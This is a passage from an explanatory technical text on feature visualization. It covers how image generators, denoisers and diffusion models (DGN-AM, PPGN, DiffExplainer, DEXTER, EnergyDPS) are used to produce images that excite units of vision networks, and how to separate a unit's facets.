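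That was the main argument for optimizing an image. For the dumbbells that came with arms, unweighted VITAL would tend to draw the arm because the photographs contain it. The weighted version should omit an arm that doesn't affect the unit, but only if LRP assigns the relevance correctly. The evidence for that in *VITAL* consists mostly of examples judged by eye. For the mushroom, one could cover the stem in real photographs and see whether the "agaric" score falls.

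## How does a trained image generator keep the result realistic?

VITAL needs a new set of reference photographs for every unit. A trained image generator learns what photographs look like once, and researchers can then use it for many units. The generator is a function G that turns a short list of numbers, the code h, into an image:

x = G(h)

The search changes the code h instead of the pixels. Backpropagation runs from the unit to the pixels as usual, then continues through the generator to h, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. In the method that popularized this approach, the code has 4,096 entries and the image has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. Each entry therefore affects many pixels together, and most possible images have no code.

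Fourier coefficients can still describe practically every image, whereas a generator can be limited to some of them. For the two-pixel unit 4x₁ − 3x₂, the image of length 1 with the highest activation is (0.8, −0.6), which gives 5. If a generator can only produce two equal pixels, G(h) = (h, h), its best image of length 1 is (0.71, 0.71), which gives only 0.71. The same image is also its best for the unit 3x₁ + 4x₂, where the activation is 4.95. The two units respond to very different patterns, and only the activations show that the image is a poor fit for the first one.

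### DGN-AM

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, called their method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, had already trained suitable generators, each of which redraws a photograph from its activations in one layer of a classifier. For fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, the training works as follows:

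1. Run a photograph x through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations of fc6. These are the code h.
2. Let G draw an image from h.
3. Calculate the error λ₁‖G(h) − x‖² + λ₂‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ₃ log D(G(h)).
4. Adjust G's weights to lower the error, and continue with other photographs.

C gives the activations of CaffeNet's last pooling layer. D is a discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to distinguish photographs from generated images, and D(G(h)) is its estimate of the probability that the generated image is a photograph.

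All three terms are necessary. With only the pixel error, the images are blurry, because fc6 doesn't record the exact position of each detail, and averaging over the possible positions minimizes the expected error. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes, where drawing the stripes one stripe-width out of place gives twice the error of drawing plain grey. With only the feature error, high-frequency artifacts appear, because many unnatural images have nearly the same activations as a photograph. The discriminator can detect both faults, but training against a discriminator is unstable, and the pixel error stabilizes it.

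To visualize a unit, DGN-AM maximizes

a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖, with λ = 0.005

The generator was trained only on codes of real photographs, and an arbitrary list of 4,096 numbers may not resemble any such code. DGN-AM therefore also clips each entry to a range from zero to three standard deviations, measured on validation photographs. Clipping improved the images substantially, but it limits each entry separately, so it still allows combinations that no photograph would produce.

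Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for λ, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was, so choosing settings by appearance doesn't select for images that activate the neuron more strongly.

### What the generator could draw

The generator was trained only on ImageNet photographs, and its codes came from CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on networks with other training data or architectures. For an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of places, it produced good pictures of scenes that aren't ImageNet classes, such as ballrooms and jail cells. The pictures were less sharp for a modified CaffeNet trained to recognize 101 human activities in video. Quality also fell for GoogLeNet, and fell further for a 50-layer ResNet, though both were trained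 on ImageNet. The cause could be that these architectures differ from CaffeNet, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, a blurrier picture from ResNet doesn't show that ResNet has learned blurrier features.

The choice of layer used to train the generator had a large effect on the composition. Nguyen and colleagues visualized CaffeNet with four generators, two trained on codes from convolutional layers and two on codes from fully connected layers. The convolutional codes gave repeated fragments, while the fully connected codes gave coherent objects. One explanation is that each entry of a convolutional code describes only a small area and nothing coordinates the areas, whereas an entry from fc6, a fully connected layer, can affect the whole picture. CaffeNet was the network visualized in every case, so whether a DGN-AM picture shows a single complete object depends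 partly on the choice of generator.

### Treating the image as a random sample

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, gave activation maximization a probabilistic reading and derived a new method, PPGN, from it. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and p(y|x) the probability that the classifier gives to label y. Their product is the joint probability of image and label:

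p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

For a fixed class c, the probability of an image given the class is then p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x) / p(c). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x) − log p(c)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it disappears from the gradient. An algorithm from statistics, Langevin sampling, follows this gradient in small steps and adds random noise to each one. Over many steps, it visits images about as often as their probability requires. With a separate weight for each part, the update is

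x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise of standard deviation ε₃

The first part moves the image towards likely images of any kind, and the second moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to c. The noise produces variety by keeping the search from settling on one peak.

The derivation also gives a reason to maximize the log probability instead of the logit, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this worked well. For a hidden neuron, they applied the softmax across the channels at one position. This treats the channels like classes, only one of which can be right, although several channels often respond to the same thing.

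### Getting the direction from a denoiser

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder can supply this. It is a network that receives images with added noise and learns to reproduce the clean originals. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that for an ideal denoiser r and Gaussian noise of variance σ²,

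(r(x) − x) / σ² ≈ ∇log p(x)

and that the approximation becomes exact as σ goes to zero. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the idea to earlier work by Vincent. The best guess at the clean original is an average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how common they are. Denoising therefore moves an image towards its more common neighbours.

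Suppose an image is a single number, normally distributed across photographs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then ∇log p(x) = −x, which is −2 at x = 2. If the noise has variance 0.25, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 1/1.25 and turns 2 into 1.6. The formula gives (1.6 − 2)/0.25 = −1.6, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. With a noise variance of 0.01, it gives −1.98.

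Applied to pixels, this worked poorly. The images became blurry and hardly changed over hundreds of steps. A separate denoiser for fc6 codes gave pictures much like those of DGN-AM. The version with the best images needed no separate denoiser, because the generator can turn a code into an image and CaffeNet's first layers, E, can turn the image back into a code:

h ← h + ε₁(E(G(h)) − h) + ε₂∇log p(c|G(h)) + noise

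Even if h is an implausible code, the generator still tends to produce something like a photograph. That picture's code is more plausible than h, and the step moves h towards that code.

This version doesn't quite follow the theory. Its generator was trained without noise on the code, so Alain and Bengio's proof doesn't cover it, although the generator tolerated noise of up to 20% of the average activation. The theory also gives both gradients the same weight, but PPGN set the prior's weight, ε₁, to 0.00001 and the classifier's, ε₂, to 1. The prior can still have an effect, because the gradient of log p(c|x) shrinks in proportion to 1 − p(c|x) as the classifier becomes certain. The noise had a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷, so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it away when it is added to an average code entry of about 10. Nguyen and colleagues say they included the noise to make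 the method a proper sampler and that tiny amounts gave better images than larger ones. In practice, PPGN is closer to optimization with a learned regularizer than to random sampling.

They also varied ε₁, the weight on making the image likely, for the class "planetarium". With ε₁ at zero, the search stayed at one picture. With a small weight, it moved from one planetarium to another. With a large weight, it drifted to generic images unrelated to planetariums, which no longer showed what the unit responds to.

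### Older regularizers as crude priors

Any penalty R(x) corresponds to the prior p(x) ∝ exp(−R(x)), since log p(x) is −R(x) plus a constant. Each regularizer therefore favors a certain kind of image, even when there is no unit to excite.

| Regularizer | Images drawn from the corresponding prior |
|---|---|
| None | Static, since all images are equally likely |
| Penalty on squared pixel values | Static with limited contrast |
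| Penalty on squared differences between neighbours | Soft clouds |
| MACO's fixed strengths with random phases | Clouds with the average spectrum of photographs |

The clouds in the third row have roughly the same balance of low frequencies as photographs, because the penalty on a low-frequency wave grows with f², which makes its typical strength under this prior proportional to 1/f. A generator has also learned how waves line up to form an edge or an eye. This makes its pictures look much better, but it also means they can include whole objects that the unit doesn't respond to.

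Random transformations don't fit this scheme as neatly, because they change the second part of the update rather than the first. "Plug & Play Generative Networks" (PPGN) represents them as a general operation on the image. None of these older methods adds noise at each step, so any variety in their results comes from different starting points.

### A whole dog from a fur detector

*Feature Visualization* raises the main objection to learned priors, that it may be hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior. Nguyen and two colleagues give the same warning in their 2019 survey, although all three helped develop DGN-AM.

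Suppose a unit detects only fur texture and responds equally to a bare patch of fur and to a whole dog with the same fur. If whole dogs are 99 times as likely under p(x) as bare patches, then 99% of the sampled images that show either will show a whole dog, because the unit's equal response cancels out of the comparison. The generator therefore supplies the head and legs in these images, even though the unit detects only the fur.

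The sampler correctly shows which natural images excite the unit, and most of these do contain dogs. But it doesn't show what in those images excites the unit any better than a collection of photographs would. A more accurate p(x) makes this problem worse, because it reproduces more exactly which things occur together.

A milder form of the problem also occurs without a generator. In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimized image for unit 143 of a GoogLeNet layer seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the search had to produce several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

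DGN-AM's pictures for dog classes tended to show patches of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs, so at least this generator doesn't turn all fur into dogs. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes, including "Irish terrier" and "school bus", and moved the few photographs that showed the whole object in a standard view into new classes. For a network trained with these extra classes, DGN-AM drew whole terriers and buses for the new outputs. Only 4% of the original terrier photographs had shown the whole dog in a standard view, compared with 49% for "brambling", a bird that DGN-AM had drawn whole from the start. The composition of the pictures therefore reflected the photographs that each output had learned from.

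### Can one separate the two contributions?

The most direct evidence that the generator doesn't fully determine the image comes from networks trained on altered photographs. Nguyen and colleagues trained three CaffeNets, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator produced jumbled objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, respectively, for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones.

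This shows that the generator can draw unnatural images when activating the unit requires them. But each network had to distinguish, say, a brambling from a jumbled brambling, so training encouraged the output for the jumbled class to respond to the jumbling itself. The fur detector responds equally with or without a dog, and the experiment doesn't show what the generator draws in such a case.

The quality of the network being visualized also matters. With the same generator, CaffeNets trained on 10% or 25% of ImageNet gave worse pictures than one trained on all of it. The pictures from the 10% network were still recognizable, although it classified only 20.2% of validation photographs correctly. Perhaps the network had learned more about how the classes look than its accuracy suggests, or perhaps the generator supplied the missing detail.

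Comparing the generator's picture with one made using a weaker prior can identify parts that the generator didn't supply. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's pictures for hidden neurons in all eight layers of CaffeNet with pictures from an older method, which used a smoothness penalty and started from an average of photographs. The two sets of pictures often indicated that a neuron detects the same thing, but for some neurons the older method produced human or animal faces that DGN-AM drew badly. A generator can therefore also hide a feature that it can't draw. Details that appear only in the generator's picture remain uncertain, because the method with the weaker prior may be unable to produce them even if the neuron responds to them.

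Another way to check which details affect the unit's response is to repeat the optimization with a different generator. This only helps if the two generators tend to produce different images. Two generators trained on ImageNet would both tend to put fur on animals, so getting an animal from both would be little evidence that the unit responds to the animal itself. A generator trained on scenes might put the fur on a rug. If the unit responded as strongly to the rug as to a dog from an ImageNet generator, the dog was not essential to the response.

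Xiao and Kreiman (2020) did swap generators in *XDream*, but for a different purpose. Their method evolves the generator's input codes by recombining those that activate the unit most, so it needs only the unit's activation, not its gradient. After 10,000 trial images, it found one that raised CaffeNet's "goldfish" output to 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Several generators reached similar activations, including one trained on places. Images from the ImageNet generator also beat the best photograph for most layers of five newer networks. Such an image must contain something that excites the unit strongly, but it may contain other things too, and Xiao and Kreiman didn't test which parts mattered.

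Untrained networks are a useful control because their preferred images could show how much realism to expect from the generator alone. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* used XDream with a generator trained on natural images to make preferred images for units in an untrained network. If one of these images contains a convincing face, the unit may be responding to a face-like arrangement by chance, but details such as the skin and eyelashes would come from the generator, since the network has not learned from any photographs.

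The most convincing reply is to run the final test without the generator. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using DGN-AM to produce images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. The researchers then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with an image editor. The caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed the error that the synthetic images had suggested. For the fur detector, one could similarly crop a photograph of a dog until only fur remained and see whether the activation fell.

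### What replaced these generators

PPGN's images were impressive when it was presented in 2017. Another network assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real photographs and 10.1% of images from AC-GAN, a generator with half the resolution. But PPGN's Inception Score was 60.6, well below the 210.4 for real photographs. BigGAN later scored far higher than PPGN, although differences in image size make the comparison rough.

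The fc6 generator stayed in use longer in neuroscience, where a small code helps because experimenters can show an animal only a limited number of images. Two teams used DGN-AM's or PPGN's generators to make images for neurons in macaques, and some of the images resembled monkeys and the people the animals often saw. For artificial networks, researchers now tend to use diffusion models. These also learn by removing noise, so they provide the same direction towards likely images, but at many noise levels instead of one.

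## How are diffusion models used to sample images that excite a unit?

A diffusion model is a generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. It uses a denoiser like the one in the previous section, but trained on many amounts of noise. To generate an image, one starts with pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate a clean image, moves a little way towards that estimate, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also give the denoiser a description, which CLIP's text encoder has turned into vectors. They save computation by working on a compressed code of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

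There are two ways to get a diffusion model to generate images that excite a unit. One is to search for a text prompt that produces such images. The other is to adjust every denoising step using the gradient of the unit's activation.

### Searching for a prompt

A text encoder represents each word, or piece of a word, by a vector. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, combine a few fixed words with free vectors that need not correspond to any word. This combination is called a soft prompt. Each step of their method, DiffExplainer, works as follows:

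1. Draw new random noise.
2. Generate an image from the noise and the current prompt.
3. Run the image through the classifier and record a neuron's activation or a class's log probability.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier and the diffusion model, and change only the free vectors.

If the noise were the same at every optimization step, the prompt would fit that noise and work poorly with any other. Ordinary diffusion can take hundreds of steps, and backpropagating through them takes a lot of compute, so DiffExplainer uses a faster variant that needs fewer than ten. The finished prompt can generate any number of images. Fixed words in the prompt also give some control over what the images show. For example, starting the prompt with "A texture of" shows which textures raise a class's score.

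DiffExplainer produced flowers without a bee for CaffeNet's "bee" output, American flags for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". DGN-AM drew bees for the "bee" output. Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM hides such biases because its generator can only reproduce the kind of images it was trained on. This can't be the whole explanation. If CaffeNet learned to associate bees with flowers, its training photographs contain flowers, so a generator trained on them should be able to draw some. The flower images suggest that flowers alone raise the "bee" output, but not that they raise it more than a bee does. The search also depends on the random start and sometimes gets stuck at a local optimum.

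Pennisi and colleagues ran a more convincing test with a known bias. They trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age from photographs of faces in which everyone in a given age range belonged to the same ethnic group. DiffExplainer's images for each age range showed the corresponding ethnicity as well as signs of age.

DiffExplainer also tried to detect such shortcuts automatically. The Salient ImageNet dataset contains human judgments of the five most important components for each class in the layer before the logits of a robust ResNet-50. A component is "core" if it responds to the object and "spurious" if it responds to something that accompanies the object. DiffExplainer generated ten images per component, and a segmentation system measured how much of each image the object covered. A component counted as spurious if the average coverage was below a threshold.

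Across 90 classes, this agreed well with the human labels (over 80% for animals) when a class's five components were all core or all spurious. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the drop to the human labels. Their objective could also be responsible, because it included the class's log probability as well as the component's activation. In a mixed class, the search could raise the class score by generating the object, even when the component responds only to the background.

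### Prompts made of real words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt made of actual words, because people can't read a soft prompt. It gives BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, a sentence with several blanks. A few vectors placed before the sentence influence BERT's choices, and the search changes only these vectors. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the classifier evaluates the image. Choosing a word is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so DEXTER uses Gumbel-softmax, which selects one word but computes the gradient as if the choice were gradual.

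The gradient was still too weak after passing through so many networks. So for each blank, DEXTER tracks which word has worked best on average and also trains the free vectors to make BERT predict that word. With several blanks, this raised the average share of images that activated the intended class from about 12% to 75%.

The table compares DEXTER with other prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, half labelled spurious and half core. It shows the average number of images, out of 100 generated, that activated the class.

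| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

For core classes, DEXTER's words hardly improve on the class name. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the spurious classes, where the classifier relies on something the class name doesn't describe. The results varied a lot between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 45. The DiffExplainer row uses captions, so it doesn't measure how well DiffExplainer's own soft prompts work.

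Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the words on real photographs. A classifier of blond hair, given standard training on the CelebA dataset, classified only 47.7% of its worst group correctly, because few of the blond people in the training photographs were men. DEXTER found words that activate the classifier's outputs, and CLIP then selected the photographs that match them. Retraining the classifier to do well on these groups raised the worst group's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 90.0% when people labelled the groups. On a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds, the worst group's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.5%, though another method reached 92.4%. The retraining needs photographs, although the search for words does not. These results are better evidence than ratings of pictures because they depend on whether the words match real photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

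DEXTER can also write a report on a classifier's biases. It generates 50 images for a class, captions them with a language model and has the model summarize the captions. People rated the reports on age classifiers with and without a gender bias 4.01 out of 5 on average. The reports had an average similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical) to reports written from the training photographs. This similarity is hard to interpret because reports that one language model writes in the same format will resemble each other anyway.

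### The distribution closest to natural images

The method of Zhou and colleagues, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. It aims to sample from a particular distribution of images, which they derive as follows. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. They look for a distribution q with an average activation of at least m that otherwise differs from p as little as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

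KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when q often produces images that are rare under p. The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how strongly activation counts. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for log p(x), and substitute the result into the divergence. For any distribution q, this gives

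KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average of s under q) − log Z

If β is set so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m, any other distribution with an average activation of at least m is further from p, because its second term is at least as large and its first term is positive instead of zero. If natural images already have an average activation of m or more, β is zero and q is p.

Suppose there are only two images, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and activations of 0 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, and the average activation rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The common image remains slightly more likely, although it doesn't activate the unit. Pure maximization always returns the second image, and q_β approaches this as β grows. With β = 3, the second image has a probability of about 0.98.

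If s is the log probability of class c and β = 1, then q_β is proportional to p(x) p(c|x), which is PPGN's target distribution. The derivation extends that target to activations that aren't probabilities.

In images sampled at lower activations, one DINOv3 feature responded mainly to green surfaces with line markings, like those of a tennis court. Images sampled at higher activations consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the images with the strongest activations would probably think the feature detects balls and miss its response to the court.

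### Why a single maximum can be untypical

A search with a regularizer R maximizes s(x) − λR(x), so it finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The peak of a distribution can look very different from nearly all samples drawn from it. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every sequence that occurs has around 60 heads.

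Zhou and colleagues make the same point with d normally distributed numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The most likely point is all zeros, but a sample's typical distance from it is about √d, and the probability that a sample is less than half that distance away is at most exp(−9d/64). For an image with 150,528 numbers, the typical distance is 388 and the bound is exp(−21,168). If zero stands for mid-grey, the most likely image is plain grey, but almost every sample looks like random noise.

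Something similar could happen with a unit that many small details excite. The image at the peak would contain all of these details at once, while most natural images that activate the unit contain only some. The calculation doesn't show how large this effect is for real units. The effect is a drawback only for someone who wants to know what usually activates the unit, since the maximum still shows what activates it most.

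### Guiding every denoising step

EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without text. At each step, the diffusion model estimates a clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x and takes its ordinary denoising step. EnergyDPS then adds a multiple of the gradient of s(x̂₀) with respect to x. The network under study therefore receives a cleaned-up image even early in the process. The method requires no extra training.

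This only approximates sampling from q_β. Many clean images could lie behind a noisy one, and exact guidance would use

log(average of exp(β s(x₀)) over the possible clean images x₀)

EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single estimated image. If half of the possible images had an activation of 0 and half had 4, the exact value for β = 1 would be about 3.3. The estimated image would be a blurry mixture of all of them, which might hardly activate the unit. One could train a network to predict the exact value, but training a separate network for every unit and every β is impractical for thousands of features.

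In the experiments, the guidance also turns off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen level. This keeps a few extreme activations from dominating, but it also makes the samples gather near that level instead of following the exponential formula that EnergyDPS aims for.

### What a prompt cannot express

DiffExplainer and DEXTER can only produce distributions that some prompt can generate. The formula for KL(q‖p) shows that if such a distribution q reaches the required activation, it is further from natural images than q_β is, by at least KL(q‖q_β). Zhou and colleagues call this the prompt information bottleneck. This extra distance may be small for a class such as "bee", because the classifier learned from named categories, but it may be large for a hidden feature that responds to a mesh with a particular spacing, which a caption would rarely mention. Soft prompts can go beyond existing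 words, but they still pass through an encoder trained on captions.

The theorem gives no estimate of this loss, but some experiments suggest that it matters. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare generated images with heatmaps of a classifier's attention. Participants preferred DEXTER for meaning and context but DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour, which is consistent with real words losing visual detail. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes and reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. However, this was only one feature, and DEXTER's developers had tested it on classifiers.

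DiffExplainer activated the wing-like feature strongly. Across many features, though, its images tended to show different subjects from the top photographs and the images made by MACO and EnergyDPS. Zhou and colleagues see this as a failure of prompts. But if its images activate a feature as strongly as the others do, they may also reveal something the feature responds to that the other methods miss.

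Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that activation alone does little to determine an image. They guided the sampling with both a DINOv3 feature and CLIP's match to a description of a shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the match with the description rose from 4 to 41, and the subject of the images changed completely. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against adding a second objective, as DiffExplainer does when it looks for spurious components. The diffusion model influences EnergyDPS's images in a similar way, because it also affects which of the images with equal activation are produced.

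### The comparison on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on a middle layer of a convolutional DINOv3 model. They then visualized 100 randomly chosen features with MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs, and the three methods' average activations were 16.5, 15.3 and 16.2, respectively.

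Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time without knowing the method. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear).

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
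| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

Zhou and colleagues report average human ratings of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These figures match the averages for only the first three of the four raters. Averaging all four gives 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. Every rater scored EnergyDPS highest, but its lead over MACO ranges from 0.13 to 2.55, and four raters are too few to estimate the size of that lead.

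It is also unclear how well the baseline represents MACO, because Zhou and colleagues describe it as optimizing pixels, but MACO optimizes only phases. More importantly, the ratings measure whether four images seem to share a concept, not whether that concept activates the feature. This favors a diffusion model that draws recognizable objects. A stricter test would have people use their descriptions to predict the feature's activation on new photographs.

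EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, twice as long as MACO but less than half of DiffExplainer's 217 seconds. It also needed almost twice as much memory as MACO. Zhou and colleagues list the many sampling steps as a limitation. Searching all of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, although a single pass through the photographs could record the activations of all features at once.

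The other limitation they acknowledge is a bias towards natural-looking explanations, which can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Under the formula for q_β with β = 1, a pattern whose activation is 10 higher than that of ordinary images becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to them. If it was a billion times rarer to begin with, it will still almost never appear.

The choice of diffusion model matters too. When Zhou and colleagues used one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another measure hardly changed. They didn't report whether people interpreted a feature the same way with both diffusion models, which would have helped separate the feature's contribution from the diffusion model's.

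## How can one show the different kinds of image a unit responds to?

Activation maximization usually produces just one image for a unit, whereas a diffusion model can sample many different images that excite it. If the unit responds to several visually distinct kinds of image, called facets, one image can't show them all. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with three units of GoogLeNet. Unit 143 of the layer mixed4a is the fur detector from an earlier section. Its optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head and had only downward-curving edges, but a more varied set of images included one with upward curves. Unit 9 of mixed5a, a later layer, responds to several kinds of ball, and unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars.

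Some units respond to things that seem unrelated, rather than to variations on one concept, such as different balls. Researchers call these units polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) summarizes one theory, that features have to share neurons, as Ghiasi and colleagues suggested for transformers. If so, a combination of neurons may be a better target for activation maximization than any single one.

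Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable. They say that when a unit has several facets, a search often produces either an incomprehensible overlay of them or an image of only one.

Trying several random starts doesn't reliably reveal the different kinds of image a unit responds to. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, show this with a model of a complex cell. Complex cells, found in the visual cortex, respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the bright stripes fall. In the model, every stripe position gives at least 80% of the maximum response, but one position gives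 the strongest response, and four of six random starts ended there. The resulting picture looks the same as one for a cell that responds to stripes only in that position.

### Grouping photographs first

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, used photographs to separate the facets of AlexNet's class outputs:

1. Record the activations of fc7, the layer just before the logits, for photographs of the class.
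2. Sort the photographs into groups with similar activations. The groups differ in such things as the object's scale, angle or colour.
3. Find out which fc7 neurons are active for one group.
4. Maximize the class's logit with the other fc7 neurons switched off.

Wei and colleagues maximize the class's logit and use the cluster only to decide which neurons stay on, although *Feature Visualization* describes their method as optimizing for the centre of each cluster. Suppose the "orange" logit is 2h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ responds to whole oranges and h₂ to slices. An ordinary search raises both, so the image mixes whole oranges with slices. With h₂ switched off, only whole oranges raise the logit.

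The drawback is that the picture is optimized for an altered network. If the logit also contained −3h₃ and the mask switched off h₃, the search could add things to the picture that lower the logit in the original network. Running the finished picture through the original network would reveal this.

Wei and colleagues also tried random masks that switched off half of the neurons in fc6 and fc7, as AlexNet's training procedure does. Different masks gave objects in different poses, species, layouts and scales, while the random start had less effect on the style. They separated facets by location too, by restricting the search to part of the 6 × 6 grid in the last pooling layer. For "terrier", every part gave a dog's head, but for "monastery", the top gave domes, the middle gave windows and the bottom gave doors.

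The colours are less informative. Wei and colleagues produced six images with very different colour schemes whose activations in the last pooling layer differed by less than 1% from those of the original photograph. To get natural colours, they added a penalty that keeps each small patch of the image close to a patch from a real photograph. When they visualized a class output, these patches came from photographs of that class. A difference in colour between two of their facets may therefore come from the photograph patches.

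In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues leave the network unchanged and use clusters to choose the starting image. For a class output of CaffeNet, the procedure is:

1. Record the 4,096 activations of fc7 for each of the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs.
2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most.
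3. Reduce these to two numbers with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar photographs close together on a map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average position of its photographs, and repeats.
5. Average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest each centre.
6. Start activation maximization from each of the ten averages.

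For a hidden unit, the method clusters the 1,000 validation photographs (or patches of them) that activate the unit most.

The pictures for "bell pepper" showed a single red pepper, groups of peppers, yellow peppers and green ones on the plant. Those for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop. The colours also looked more natural than those from earlier methods.

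Some of what appears in these images comes from the averaged photographs used as starting points. The centre-biased search described earlier produced a milk can with no surroundings when it started without an average, and a milk can on a table when it started from an average with a blurry brown surface. The table may raise the "milk can" score, but this comparison can't establish that because the brown surface was already in the average.

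The centre-biased search has five phases. The first three run for 150 steps each, at image widths of 227, 272 and 327 pixels, with random crops that stay near the centre. The fourth updates only the centre for 30 steps, and the fifth runs for ten steps with crops that can fall anywhere. Combining this search with the averaged starting images did not substantially improve the results, perhaps because most of the averages already have an object in the middle.

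Starting the search from an image of one facet doesn't guarantee that it will produce an image of that facet. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, the search produced a whole pepper. They suggest that the network may never have learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so much more common that the search ends at one from most starting points. Failing to produce a facet is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. When they started from blends of two photographs from different clusters, the search usually produced one kind of image or the other instead of a hybrid.

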